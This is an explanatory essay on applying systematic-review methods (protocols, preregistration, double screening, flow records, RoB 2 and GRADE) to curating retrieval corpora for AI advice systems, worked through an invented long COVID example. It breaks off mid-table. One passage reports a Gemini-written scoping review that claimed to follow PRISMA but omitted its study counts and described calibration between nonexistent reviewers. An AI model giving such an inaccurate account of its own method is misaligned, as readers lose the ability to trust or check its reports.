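# Using systematic review standards to govern the sources AI systems draw on for advice

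## What systematic reviewers do and how it could apply to AI sources

Many AI systems that give advice on health, law or money first search a chosen collection of documents, then write the answer from what they find. This collection is called the retrieval corpus, and the person or organization that decides what goes into it is the curator. A curator who includes one guideline and leaves out another changes the advice, and users may never know that someone made that choice.

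Medicine has worked on a similar problem for about forty years. A systematic review is a study that finds, selects and appraises all the evidence on a question by a stated method, so that the reviewer's preferences do not decide which evidence counts. One proposal is to hold the people who curate AI sources to the same rules. The rules fit imperfectly because a review answers one question fixed in advance, while a corpus must serve thousands that have not yet been asked.

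### How retrieval-augmented generation answers a question

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers at Meta AI introduced in 2020. The system gives a language model passages from a corpus, and the model writes its answer from them. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this as combining the memory in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, with a second memory, a store of text outside the model that the system consults when asked a question.

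*Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for clinicians who treat long COVID, which shows the steps on a small scale. The chatbot draws on four sources, and the core one holds only eight guidance and consensus documents. The process for that core is as follows.

1. Software splits the eight documents into short passages, or chunks. There are 395 of them.
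2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts of similar meaning get vectors that lie close together. The vectors go into an index.
3. When a clinician asks a question, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*. The index ranks every chunk by the straight-line distance between *q* and the chunk's own vector *c*, which is the square root of Σ(*qᵢ* − *cᵢ*)². The 25 nearest chunks go forward.
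4. The system puts those chunks into the prompt with the question and whatever the other three sources returned. The model writes an answer with source markers in it, and a last piece of software turns the markers into numbered references.

About 6% of the core corpus reaches the model for any one question. Distance measures similarity of meaning, not whether a passage is sound, current or free of commercial influence. *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who needs an exercise plan after heart surgery. A RAG system may have the new authoritative guideline but give it no more weight than the scattered observational studies that came before it.

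People make many decisions about an AI system before anyone asks it a question. For the long COVID chatbot, someone picked the eight documents, set the number 25, and decided that consensus guidance would frame every answer while users could switch off the other sources. One of the eight documents is about ME/CFS, a related illness, so including it meant judging that guidance on ME/CFS is relevant to long COVID. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Applications, Technical Characteristics, and Evaluation Approaches of Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Nursing*, reviewed 28 studies and found that they also differed in how they split up text, which embedding model they used, how many passages they retrieved and how they worded the prompt. All of these choices shape the answer, but the system can only retrieve passages from the documents chosen for it.

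A hypothetical health service builds a corpus for advice on exercise with long COVID. Its curator admits trials of supervised rehabilitation but no guidance on relapse after exertion. When a user asks whether to start jogging again, the model receives many passages in favour of exercise, and nothing in the ranking shows that the guidance on relapse is missing.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train an existing model further on examples, which changes its weights. Someone still has to choose the examples, but readers have no retrieved passage to check a given sentence against. If a curator deletes a document from a retrieval corpus and its index, the system can't retrieve it for the next answer, whereas deleting a fine-tuning example has no effect until someone trains the model again. Developers can use both methods together, though *Integrating Fine-Tuning and Retrieval-Augmented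 Generation for Healthcare AI Systems*, a review that screened 266 records, found only seven studies that did. Even without fine-tuning, a RAG system still has what its model learned in the original training, so a curator controls only part of what goes into an answer.

### Why systematic reviews arose

For most of the twentieth century, a doctor who wanted to know whether a treatment worked would read a textbook chapter or review article in which an expert summed up the studies that seemed important. In the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers describe two studies that found problems with these summaries. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow showed that reviews in the major general medical journals usually ignored basic scientific principles. In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues compared thirty years of expert recommendations on heart attacks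 with what the combined results of the trials available at each date could have shown. Thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve clots, cut deaths by about a fifth, but 13 years passed between when the trials could have proved this and when more than half the experts recommended the drugs, even for specific indications. For antiplatelet drugs the lag was ten years. Experts also missed that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat was raising mortality.

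This evidence comes from one disease, but it is directly relevant to AI sources because textbooks and expert reviews are the sources a curator would think safest to include. Five years after a systematic review had shown the benefits of thrombolysis, the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still stated that they were not established. A RAG system that quoted the textbook accurately would have repeated the error with a citation.

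In 1979 Archie Cochrane complained that the medical profession had no regularly updated critical summary of its randomised trials. The organised response was Cochrane, an international non-profit network founded in 1993 and named after him, which produces systematic reviews of health care. The EPPI-Centre's *History of systematic reviews* traces formal research synthesis outside medicine, to the social scientist Gene Glass, who combined studies of psychotherapy and of school class size in the 1970s.

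### The steps and their counterparts

In *Starting a review*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins (2024) name bias as the main problem with ad hoc searching and selection. To reduce bias, they say reviewers should make their judgements, as far as possible, in ways that do not depend on what the studies found. Reviewers therefore write a protocol before they collect anything. Cochrane will not publish a review that one person proposes to do alone, because at least two people should select studies and rate the evidence independently. It also does not allow funding from companies with an interest in the outcome.

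| Step | What reviewers do | What a curator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Fix the question, criteria and methods in writing before the search | Fix the scope and inclusion criteria of the corpus before collecting documents |
| Search | Look for every eligible study, in any language, published or not | Search named sources with recorded queries |
| Screening | Check each study against the criteria, two people independently | Check each document against the criteria and log the reason for every exclusion |
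| Risk-of-bias grading | Judge whether flaws in a study distorted its result, with a tool such as RoB 2 | Attach a grade to each document or finding |
| Certainty rating | Judge how far to trust an estimate given all the studies behind it, usually with GRADE | Store the rating so that answers can state it |
| Disclosure | Declare financial and other interests, and renew the declarations | Record the interests of authors, curators and evaluators |
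| Updating | Repeat the search and revise the review | Add new documents and withdraw retracted or outdated ones |

The protocol may matter even more for a corpus than for a review. A curator can run the system, dislike an answer, and remove the document that produced it. The removal may be an honest correction or censorship, and outsiders can hardly tell which without a plan that predates the answer. Preregistration, which means publicly depositing the protocol with a date, lets them compare the removal with that plan.

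Most of the table carries over to fields without clinical trials. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) sets out a curation policy for a tool that would help detector operators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Only sources already in official use are eligible. Experts give each document a type and a period of validity, retire or mark procedures that a newer one replaces, and keep a record of changes. Grading transfers less well, because an operating procedure has no control group to appraise and gets its authority from official approval. The same is true of a statute, so a curator of legal sources would need a different scale.

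### One question against thousands

In *Introduction*, Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024) define a systematic review as one that collates the evidence that fits pre-specified criteria to answer a specific research question. For treatments, reviewers usually state the question in four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Nearly every later step depends on those four parts.

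In the invented long COVID corpus, a reviewer asking "does supervised exercise, compared with usual care, reduce fatigue in adults?" would know at once which studies qualify. But the service's users would also ask whether they can swim, whether a fifteen-year-old can go back to football, and how to tell ordinary tiredness from a relapse. A rule that admits only randomised trials in adults leaves most of those questions without a source. A looser rule admits weaker documents and leaves no clear point at which the search is complete.

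The ratings have the same problem. A GRADE rating applies to an intervention and an outcome together, not to a document. Accordingly, Wu and colleagues' system links each of 74 trial publications to ratings for particular pairs of treatment and outcome. If no reviewer has rated an outcome, a question about it gets no rating, however good the trial. A curator could hardly commission a review for every foreseeable question, since Cumpston and colleagues report that a full review often takes more than two years from the publication of its protocol.

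Reviewers have worked at a larger scale before. Cochrane publishes overviews, which bring together several reviews on questions too broad for one. It also keeps CENTRAL, a register of reports of controlled trials. Before Cochrane existed, Chalmers and colleagues ran a project on pregnancy and childbirth, and *Systematic reviews and health policy* credits it with showing that programmes could conduct systematic reviews across an entire field of care. CENTRAL seems closest to a retrieval corpus, because it includes reports based on the type of study, regardless of the question they answer. Inclusion doesn't mean a study is of good quality, though. The childbirth project did appraise its studies, but this took a sustained programme. A curator would probably have to combine the two approaches, using broad criteria by subject and document type, with full reviews for questions that recur or where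 a wrong answer could hurt someone.

### What "auditable" means

A corpus is auditable if its records let an outsider reconstruct why the curator admitted or excluded each document, and test those decisions. Lasserson and colleagues point out that reviews can end up in legal and regulatory proceedings, and so must be "correct, and be seen to be correct". An audit trail by itself meets only the second demand. Auditability is therefore separate from accuracy, which concerns whether the advice is true, and from fairness, which concerns whether the selection slights some group of people or some defensible view. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise lists validity, transparency and fairness among separate characteristics of a trustworthy system.

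The review of RAG research by Brown and colleagues is a good example of auditable source selection. They found 4,721 records and removed 1,494 duplicates, 158 records outside their date range and 2,867 with too few citations. They screened the remaining 202, read 144 in full and kept 128, giving reasons for the final exclusions. The counts add up, and they let a critic see that the citation rule removed over nine-tenths of the distinct, in-date records. That rule is debatable because citations measure attention rather than quality, and good records do not fix that problem.

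Naming a standard achieves much less than following it. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, which covers the usual standard for reporting systematic reviews, asks for enough detail that others can judge a review's trustworthiness and replicate or update it. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, Morrone, Hortobágyi and colleagues (2025) had a Gemini model write a scoping review, which maps a field, and sent it to specialists. According to its text, the review followed the PRISMA version for scoping reviews, but it gave no count of studies at each stage and had only a remark that a flow diagram could be inserted where one belonged. It also suggested calibration between reviewers who did not exist. A curator's claim to follow PRISMA likewise deserves little credit until the logs are open.

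Reconstructing how a system produced a particular answer takes more than an auditable corpus. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a record of the prompt, the retrieved passages, the prompt template and the model's configuration. The passages need to be recorded because the same query can return different ones from the same corpus. When Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 queries on 1,060 synthetic documents in *ContextNest*, a common type of vector index returned varying sets of documents for 80% of the queries. They were comparing the index with their own tool, so the size of the effect may not be typical. However, *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the model itself generates the citations and that ordinary retrieval logs would not reveal tampering. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) warns that a system can also retrieve a relevant passage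 and then draw a conclusion that the passage does not support.

A corpus can be unfair even when it is fully documented. Suppose the curator of the invented exercise corpus includes only trials whose participants travelled to a clinic, and records this rule fully. The evidence then leaves out people too ill to travel, and the advice may be wrong for them.

### Attempts so far

Hardly anyone has tried the full set of steps on a working advice system. Wu and colleagues come closest. For the trials in their corpus, they search monthly and admit only peer-reviewed randomised trials of treatments in adults with at least 25 participants per arm. They screen with AI assistance, have clinicians adjudicate, and attach GRADE ratings. They describe no registered protocol and no check for conflicts of interest. Experts chose the eight documents that frame every answer without stated criteria, much as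 in the group's earlier test of corpus designs, *Guide-RAG* (DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

Other teams have applied individual steps of systematic review. Zhang and colleagues graded each document in a sports rehabilitation corpus from A to E by hand and used the grades in ranking. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sorts about 40,000 documents into three tiers and ties each medical claim to a versioned record, though its purpose is to score models, not to give advice. The benefits of these steps can't simply be added together, because grading helps only if screening has included the right documents, and it may add little if the screening was strict.

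Ordinary practice is further behind. Chen and colleagues found that many of the 28 nursing studies they reviewed did not report how they selected their data or took in new evidence. Only four explicitly measured retrieval performance. Readers of the other 24 have little way of knowing whether a bad answer came from the documents, the search or the model.

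## Writing the inclusion criteria and screening documents against them

A curator who wants outsiders to be able to check a corpus has to write down what belongs in it before collecting any documents. Cochrane's rules for reviewers are a good starting point because they cover the whole process, from wording a criterion to handling disagreements between two screeners, but they need some adapting to fit a corpus.

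### What a corpus protocol contains

McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024), in *Defining the criteria for including studies*, explain how reviewers turn the population, intervention and comparison in their question into inclusion criteria, then add the study designs they will accept. A corpus has no single question, so its curator has to list the classes of question it should answer and then set criteria for each class. Cochrane reviewers already do this on a small scale. A review of whether a treatment works may use different criteria for evidence on harms, costs or patients' experience, and Cochrane then expects the reviewers to search for those types of evidence too.

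For the invented corpus on exercise with long COVID, the health service might write the following protocol.

| Part of the protocol | Entry in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Classes of question | Do exercise programmes help? What harm can they do? Who should wait, and what are the signs of a relapse? What about everyday activities such as swimming or school sport? |
| Document types | Benefit: randomised trials. Harm: randomised trials, plus cohort studies and surveys that followed people for at least three months. Other classes: guidance from named health bodies that list their sources |
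| Populations | Adults and children who still have symptoms three months after a probable infection, with or without a positive test. A mixed study qualifies if most participants fit |
| Dates | 2020 onwards |
| Languages | Any, with machine translation for screening and a human check before admission |
| Search | Named databases, trial registers and health bodies' websites, with the full queries, repeated every three months |
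| Tie-break | Two people screen independently. If they disagree on a title, the document goes forward. If they disagree on a full text, a third person decides without seeing any of the system's answers |
| Amendments | A dated log with the old wording, the new wording, the reason, and whether the person who proposed the change had seen answers from the system |

Some of these entries avoid mistakes that McKenzie and colleagues warn about, such as criteria that exclude studies for no good reason. A criterion might require a diagnostic standard too new for older studies to have used, or a test too expensive for many countries. In the invented corpus, requiring a positive test would exclude many people who fell ill in early 2020, when tests were scarce. Studies often fit a criterion only in part. A review of children under 16 may find a study of 12- to 18-year-olds, and a rule that 80% of participants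 must be under 16 can't be applied if the researchers did not report how many were. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that requiring "the majority" may be enough, and accept that a looser rule leaves some room for the reviewers' own biases.

Criteria for document types should describe what researchers did, not what they called it. Cochrane's *Setting the eligibility criteria for including studies in the review* gives the example of "double blind", which may leave it unclear who was blinded. "Guideline" is just as unclear, because it can mean a document from a panel that searched the evidence or a page on a clinic's website. The health service therefore names the bodies it accepts and requires them to list their sources.

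Loosening the criteria for study design brings in more studies but also more bias. McKenzie and colleagues note that non-randomised studies on average show more extreme benefits than randomised trials, though the size and even the direction of the error are hard to predict. They still accept non-randomised studies for questions that trials can't answer, such as those about long-term harm. Rehabilitation trials may be too short to pick up relapses, so the invented corpus has looser criteria for harm than for benefit.

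Selecting studies by publication status or language can bias a corpus, because researchers may decide whether to publish, and in which language, depending on what they found. A rule that admits only peer-reviewed papers in English can therefore filter studies by their results. For this reason, Cochrane expects reviewers to include unpublished studies unless they can justify leaving them out, and Lasserson and colleagues tell reviewers not to restrict searches by language. The unpublished studies that reviewers find may also be unrepresentative, but McKenzie and colleagues consider this the smaller problem. The case for excluding unpublished studies from a corpus is that a RAG system may quote one to a patient straight away, whereas reviewers appraise a study before they use it. A curator could reasonably exclude preprints for this reason, as long as the protocol states the reason and the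 exclusion covers every preprint.

A citation threshold has a similar side effect, because new papers have had no time to collect citations. In their review of RAG research, Brown and colleagues required 30 citations for papers up to 2024 but only 15 for papers from 2025. The lower threshold helps, but a paper published the month before the search would still have had almost no chance of meeting it.

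*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* recommends publishing the name of every source searched, the date of the last search and the full query for each database. It also describes how a team reviewing treatments for overactive bladder tested its query. The team built the search from five studies it already knew about, then checked whether it found those five and three more from earlier reviews, and it found all eight. A curator can do the same with documents that experts name beforehand. Eight is a small number, though, and documents that experts already know are probably easier to find than the rest.

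### Selecting without regard to results

A criterion may refer to the question a study addressed and how the researchers conducted it, but not to what they found. Whether a criterion is biased can also depend on when reviewers chose it. Suppose they require trials to last at least twelve weeks, and this excludes most of the trials in which exercise did no good. If they set the limit before seeing the results, the effect is at worst an unlucky accident, but if they set it afterwards, nobody can tell whether they chose it because they wanted longer trials or because it made exercise look more effective.

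Cochrane therefore allows reviewers to amend their criteria if they document a justification, but never on the basis of the findings. Lasserson and colleagues call exclusions "highly susceptible to bias" when reviewers already know how they will affect the result. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* also forbids reviewers to drop a study solely because it reports an outcome in an unusable form, since its researchers may have reported the outcome badly because it disappointed them. Reviewers may exclude a study that never measured the outcome, so they have to find out whether the outcome was unmeasured or just badly reported.

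Many protocol amendments are legitimate. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, the 2009 predecessor of the current standard, mentions extending the search period and broadening criteria that proved too narrow. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of observational studies, allows reviewers to adapt the protocol to the number and type of studies available, but not to their results.

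The equivalent rule for a corpus would be that nobody changes a criterion because of the answers it produced. This is harder to follow than the reviewers' rule because a review team sees its result once, near the end, while a curator sees thousands of answers, some of which will be wrong in ways that could hurt people.

Say that someone testing the invented corpus asks about going back to jogging and gets an encouraging answer that doesn't mention relapse. Ignoring this would be irresponsible, but deleting the two trials that the answer cited would be selection by result. The curator could instead check the protocol, find that the three-month minimum for cohort studies of harm excludes short studies that recorded symptoms in the days after exercise, and remove the minimum. Someone then checks the earlier exclusions against the new wording, and all documents that meet the new criteria go in,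 including any study that found little risk. The log records that an answer prompted the change. Either approach may make the system's advice on jogging more cautious, but only the second lets an outsider see a rule and check that the curator applied it evenly.

This procedure reduces the bias but does not remove it. The curator looked for a gap because the answer seemed wrong, and might not have looked if an equally incomplete answer had been more agreeable. One partial remedy is to check a random sample of answers on a fixed schedule, so that welcome answers get the same scrutiny as unwelcome ones. Another is to have someone who has not seen the answers write the amendment. Both follow the logic of blinding in trials, but how well they would work for a corpus is a guess. If an answer could injure someone, the curator may have to suspend a document before settling the criterion. The curator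 should then log the suspension as temporary, with a deadline for deciding.

Breaking the rule does much less damage when the breach is declared. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* (2025), a study of reviews of animal research, excluded protocols that had started less than 466 days before data collection. The researchers took this cut-off from their own results, which a strict reading of the rule forbids. They disclosed this, explained that recent reviews would otherwise count as unpublished when they were merely unfinished, and put the data online, so readers who disagree with the cut-off can redo the calculation without it.

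### What registration does and does not prevent

In *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, Siebert, Caquelin and colleagues (2023) measured how often reviewers depart from their protocols without saying so. They checked 97 Cochrane reviews and 97 others, all published in 2018, against their registered protocols for changes in population, intervention, comparison, outcomes and study type. The non-Cochrane reviews were registered with PROSPERO, a free public register of health reviews that the University of York launched in 2011.

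| | Cochrane reviews | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with at least one such change | 53 of 97 (54.6%) | 65 of 97 (67.0%) |
| Changes not reported | 46 of 108 (42.6%) | 114 of 119 (95.8%) |
| Major changes not reported | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 44 of 46 (95.7%) |

Major changes included adding or dropping a main outcome, or studying a different population. The two groups changed their plans about equally often, and the difference in the first row could be due to chance. They differed much more in how often they disclosed the changes. Both groups had registered, so registration alone can't explain this. Cochrane has required authors to report changes since 2008, and its editorial unit has checked that they do since 2013. The checking probably matters more than the register, although the study was observational and Cochrane's authors may simply be more careful.

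These figures show that outside Cochrane, readers could hardly ever learn about a change from the review itself. The figures don't measure cheating, because Siebert and colleagues counted even small clarifications of a definition as changes. They also describe an earlier study that found no significant link between changed outcomes and favourable results, though it had too few reviews to rule one out.

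A more recent study of one field found fewer departures from protocol. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* (Santos, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 285 non-Cochrane reviews of light therapy. Only 129 had a registered protocol, and 29 of those departed from it, six in major ways such as altered outcomes. The lower rate may partly reflect a different way of counting. It may also reflect late registration, because only 88 of the 129 teams registered before they started, and a team that writes its plan halfway through has less work left in which to depart from it.

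According to *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* (2012), PROSPERO at its launch preferred teams to register before screening but accepted them until they had finished extracting data. By then a team has seen the findings of every study it included. The register's entries are also not reliably kept up to date. Santos and colleagues found that PROSPERO still listed 90 of 125 published reviews as ongoing. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses* (2026) looked at 38 reviews from nursing institutions in North Africa, half of which reported registering. Two gave a wrong registration number, and in one case the authors had used the registration of a team in another country.

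Many reviewers do not register a protocol. *The score after 10 years of registration of systematic review protocols* (2022) found protocols for 135 of 357 reviews, or 38%. Registration seems to be spreading, at least in light therapy, where more than 70% of the reviews from 2024 and 2025 had a protocol. *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews* (2023) reports that reviews with protocols published in advance score higher on AMSTAR, a checklist of review quality, but are no more complete in their reporting. Better teams may be more likely to publish protocols, so the higher scores are weak evidence that protocols improve quality.

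Registration lets outsiders compare what a review team planned with what it did. *Complement-amplified thrombotic microangiopathy in systemic lupus erythematosus and lupus nephritis* (2026), a review of a rare kidney complication of lupus, reports that the team exported its search results ten weeks before the registered start date, could not verify a planned search of a Chinese database, and used one screener instead of the registered two. Registration did not prevent any of this, but without the registered plan, a reader could not have known that the team had meant to use two screeners or search a Chinese database.

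All of this evidence comes from health reviews, and curators may behave differently. Their temptation is probably stronger, because they can test the effect of each criterion in minutes. A curator could build several corpora, run them all, and register a protocol for the one that gave the most convenient answers. The date on the deposit would be genuine but would prove very little, so the protocol should state when anyone first ran the system on any candidate documents. PROSPERO is for health reviews, so most curators would have to use a general repository such as the Open Science Framework, where Siebert and colleagues deposited their own protocol. Curators should save each amendment as a new dated version and leave the old ones in place. *An assessment of the extent to which the contents of PROSPERO records meet the systematic review protocol items in PRISMA-P* (2020) found that just over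 two thirds of PROSPERO's records have more than one version, so revision is normal and not a sign of bad faith.

### Double screening and the flow record

The search for the invented corpus returns 5,000 records after duplicates are removed. Of these, 200 meet the criteria, although nobody knows this before screening. This proportion, 4%, is realistic, since the online guide *Search strategy development* cites a study of 94 health reviews in which about 3% of search results were typically relevant.

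Sensitivity, or screening recall, is the share of eligible records that a screener admits, and specificity is the share of ineligible records that it rejects. A screener with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity admits 190 of the 200 eligible records and loses 10. It also admits 480 of the 4,800 ineligible records, so fewer than three in ten of the 670 records that go forward belong in the corpus.

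A sensitivity of 95% would be good for a person screening alone. In the randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, 280 people recruited through Cochrane's online crowd platform made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two finished reviews. About twelve people screened each abstract, and their individual sensitivity averaged 86.6%. At that rate, a single screener would miss about 27 eligible documents in the invented corpus. Full-time reviewers might do better, but the participants had completed a training exercise and worked from written criteria.

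Cochrane's rule of two independent screeners is meant to reduce such losses. Neither screener may know the other's decision, and the team must agree in advance how to resolve disagreements. Cochrane requires double screening for the final decision on the full text and considers it desirable for the first pass through titles and abstracts. How much a second screener helps depends on how the team resolves disagreements. The table below gives the expected outcome for the invented corpus if every screener has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity and they make mistakes independently.

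| Rule | Eligible admitted | Eligible lost | Ineligible admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | 190 | 10 | 480 |
| Two screeners, admit if either accepts | 199.5 | 0.5 | 912 |
| Two screeners, admit only if both accept | 180.5 | 19.5 | 48 |
| Two screeners, a third settles disagreements | 198.6 | 1.4 | 134 |

Requiring both screeners to agree loses almost twice as many eligible documents as using one screener, so dual screening is not reassuring by itself. Admitting any document that either screener accepts makes sense on the first pass, when somebody will read the full text anyway, and a third opinion makes sense at the end. Real screeners will do worse than the table suggests because they tend to misjudge the same documents, such as a relevant study with a vague abstract. In the study by Santos and colleagues, two screeners agreed on 95% of decisions, which suggests the criteria were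 clear, but two people can agree and both be wrong. Some judgement always remains, and Queen's University Library quotes the Institute of Medicine's remark that decisions on particular studies "can be subjective" even when reviewers have fixed explicit criteria beforehand.

Wrongly admitting documents is also more serious for a corpus than for a review. A reviewer who lets through 480 irrelevant abstracts wastes some reading time. If a curator treats the first pass as final, those 480 documents go into the index, where they outnumber the eligible ones and can displace them from the few places in each prompt. The invented health service therefore has people read all 670 documents admitted on the first pass in full. If they make no mistakes, 190 documents enter the corpus.

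Counting documents can also mislead. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a study from the reports about it, since one trial can produce a protocol, a main paper, a conference abstract and several later analyses. Cochrane considers counting these as separate studies an error, but keeps the secondary reports because they may hold useful detail. In a retrieval corpus, five papers from one trial can fill five places in the prompt and look like five independent confirmations. Curators should give all reports of the same study a common identifier, so that the system or its users can tell they come from one study.

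The flow record then shows what happened to every record. Page and colleagues ask reviewers to give the numbers at each stage, ideally in a diagram, and to name the studies that seem to qualify but didn't, with the reason. For the invented corpus the record would read as follows:

- 5,000 records screened by title and abstract
- 4,330 excluded at this stage
- 670 read in full
- 480 excluded after full reading, each with a reason
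- 190 admitted

Cochrane would accept a bare count of the 4,330 excluded documents, with individual reasons only for studies that a reader might expect to find. A curator should record a reason for every exclusion, because somebody who notices that a particular leaflet or trial is missing will want to know why, and storing the reason takes almost no effort. The reasons have to be specific. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* discourages "no relevant outcome data", for example, because it doesn't distinguish researchers who never measured the outcome from those who measured it but didn't report it. The flow record can't show that ten of the 4,330 were eligible, so somebody has to go back and sample the exclusions to find them.

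### Language models as screeners

Having two people read 5,000 abstracts every three months is a lot of work, and larger corpora would need far more. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* describes ways software could help before language models became common. In priority screening, a program learns from the reviewers' decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. Reviewers can then stop early, at the risk of missing relevant studies further back. A classifier scores each record, and reviewers can set a score threshold to aim for a chosen level of recall. Both methods need earlier decisions to learn from, while a language model can start from the written criteria alone.

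Brown and colleagues gave a language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, their research questions and criteria. They had it judge each of 202 records five times and took the majority verdict as a suggestion. Two people saw the suggestion and made the decision. This was cautious in that the model couldn't exclude anything by itself. But both reviewers saw the same suggestion, so their errors may no longer have been independent. It would be better for the two people to decide first and consult the model only where it disagrees with them. Repeating the judgment five times evens out random variation in the model's output, but if the model misunderstands a criterion, it will probably do so every time.

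The model saves people work when it excludes records without human review. In the invented example, people would read 670 documents instead of screening 5,000 abstracts. A model with 95% sensitivity would also miss fewer eligible records than the average single screener in the crowd trial, so a curator should compare it with human performance rather than perfection.

Overall accuracy, however, is nearly meaningless here, because a program that rejected all 5,000 records would be right 96% of the time, while the screener with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be right only 90.2% of the time. Sensitivity matters most, and it depends on the material being screened. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* warns that reviewers should use classifiers only on the kind of records they were designed for. The same caution seems sensible for language models, since a high score on drug trials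 is little evidence of how well a model will screen patient surveys or clinical guidance.

High overall sensitivity can also hide a serious gap. Suppose that 12 of the 200 eligible documents in the invented corpus concern relapse after exertion, and that the model wrongly excludes six of them because they describe "crashes" and never mention exercise programmes. If it also excludes four other eligible documents, overall sensitivity is still 95%, but sensitivity for questions about relapse is 50%, and wrong answers to those questions do the most harm. Curators should therefore report sensitivity for each class of question in the protocol.

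Measuring a model's sensitivity takes many labelled records. If a model finds 95 of 100 eligible test documents, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%. When only 4% of records are eligible, somebody has to label about 2,500 to find 100 eligible ones, which is half the pile in the invented example. A quicker test is to check whether the model admits 20 documents that experts already consider eligible. Even if it admits all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of eligible documents.

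The protocol should include the model, its version, its prompt and whether the model may exclude records without a human check. The PRISMA 2020 flow diagram has a separate line for records that automation tools removed. The prompt needs the same protection as the criteria, because a curator who rewords it after seeing which documents the model let in has in effect changed the criteria. An unannounced model update from the vendor could do the same, so a curator should rerun the labelled test set after each update.

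Making the model quote the passage behind each decision also helps. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, did this for a related task, extracting criteria and other details from published reviews. Their software discarded an answer if it could not find the supporting quotation in the text, or if a second model judged that the quotation did not support the answer. They checked 60 reviews by hand and found that this worked well where methods were set out under clear headings, but that it also discarded correct answers when the information was spread over several sentences. This suggests that, in screening, a record should go to a person whenever the model can't quote a passage that justifies excluding it. Many poorly written abstracts would probably then go to human readers, who are the right people to deal with them.

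### Fields without trials

In law and personal finance, study design can't be the main criterion for selecting documents. A tenant who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs the statute in force, and a trial couldn't provide a better answer. Curators in these fields can still keep the protocol's structure and replace only the entries about document types.

Curators can look for precedents in the collection that Achkar and colleagues built, such as what reviewers of housing policy or household debt have required of their sources. It lists 301,871 systematic reviews in 27 fields, and the team's software extracted the stated inclusion criteria of 48,010 of them. About 64% of the reviews are in medicine, however, compared with 6% in psychology and 3% in the social sciences, and the team found most of the reviews by searching for English-language ones whose titles identify them as systematic.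 The collection is more useful for finding ideas for criteria than for judging whether they work, because it links each review to everything the review cites, including background reading, and so doesn't show which documents a given criterion let in.

For legal questions, authority is the obvious substitute for study design. The protocol could admit statutes, regulations, decisions of named courts and guidance from the responsible regulator, and treat commentary as a separate class. Jurisdiction takes the place of population. Dates matter more than in medicine, because a repealed statute is wrong for today's question, whereas an old trial may still be sound. The rule against selecting by result still applies, so a curator may admit all appeal decisions on eviction from the past ten years, but not only those that tenants won. Publication bias also has a counterpart, because disputes settled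 privately produce no judgment, so a corpus of judgments gives a distorted picture of how such disputes usually end. That corpus can better support answers about what the law is than about what is likely to happen.

Personal finance mixes several kinds of question that need different sources. For tax limits and pension rules, the criteria can follow the legal model and require official documents for a stated country and tax year. A provider's own documents are the authority on a product's terms and charges, but not on whether the product is a good choice. Whether people who use a financial adviser end up better off is an empirical question, so something like study design matters again. Following McKenzie and colleagues' advice to specify features instead of labels, a curator could require studies of investment funds to include funds that later closed, deduct fees, and cover at least one market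 fall. *COSMOS-E* recommends that reviewers of observational studies list in advance the other factors that could explain a result. For studies of advisers, wealth would be at the top of the list, because richer people are more likely to hire one.

No authority or study settles some questions, such as whether to pay off a mortgage early or invest the money, because the answer depends partly on how a person feels about debt and risk. A protocol can admit documents that set out the considerations and require that they cover more than one view. But deciding which views are reasonable enough to include is a value judgement, and agreement between two independent screeners doesn't make it less one-sided if they share the same outlook.

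## Grading documents for bias and certainty

A document that passes screening may still be wrong, so reviewers appraise the documents they include. They use RoB 2 to assess the risk of bias in a single result of a randomised trial, and GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome. Neither tool produces a score for a whole document, although a document score would be easiest for a curator to store.

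### One trial through RoB 2

*Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) describes RoB 2 as a tool that assesses risk of bias for each outcome in five domains. In each domain the reviewer answers a few signalling questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". A published decision tree then turns the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

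Suppose the invented corpus on exercise for people with long COVID contains a trial of 120 people. Half did twelve weeks of supervised exercise and half had usual care. The reviewer is rating the difference between the groups in fatigue, which participants scored on a questionnaire at twelve weeks.

| Domain | What the reviewer finds in the invented trial | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation process | A computer drew up the list, and a central office kept it hidden from the staff enrolling patients | Low |
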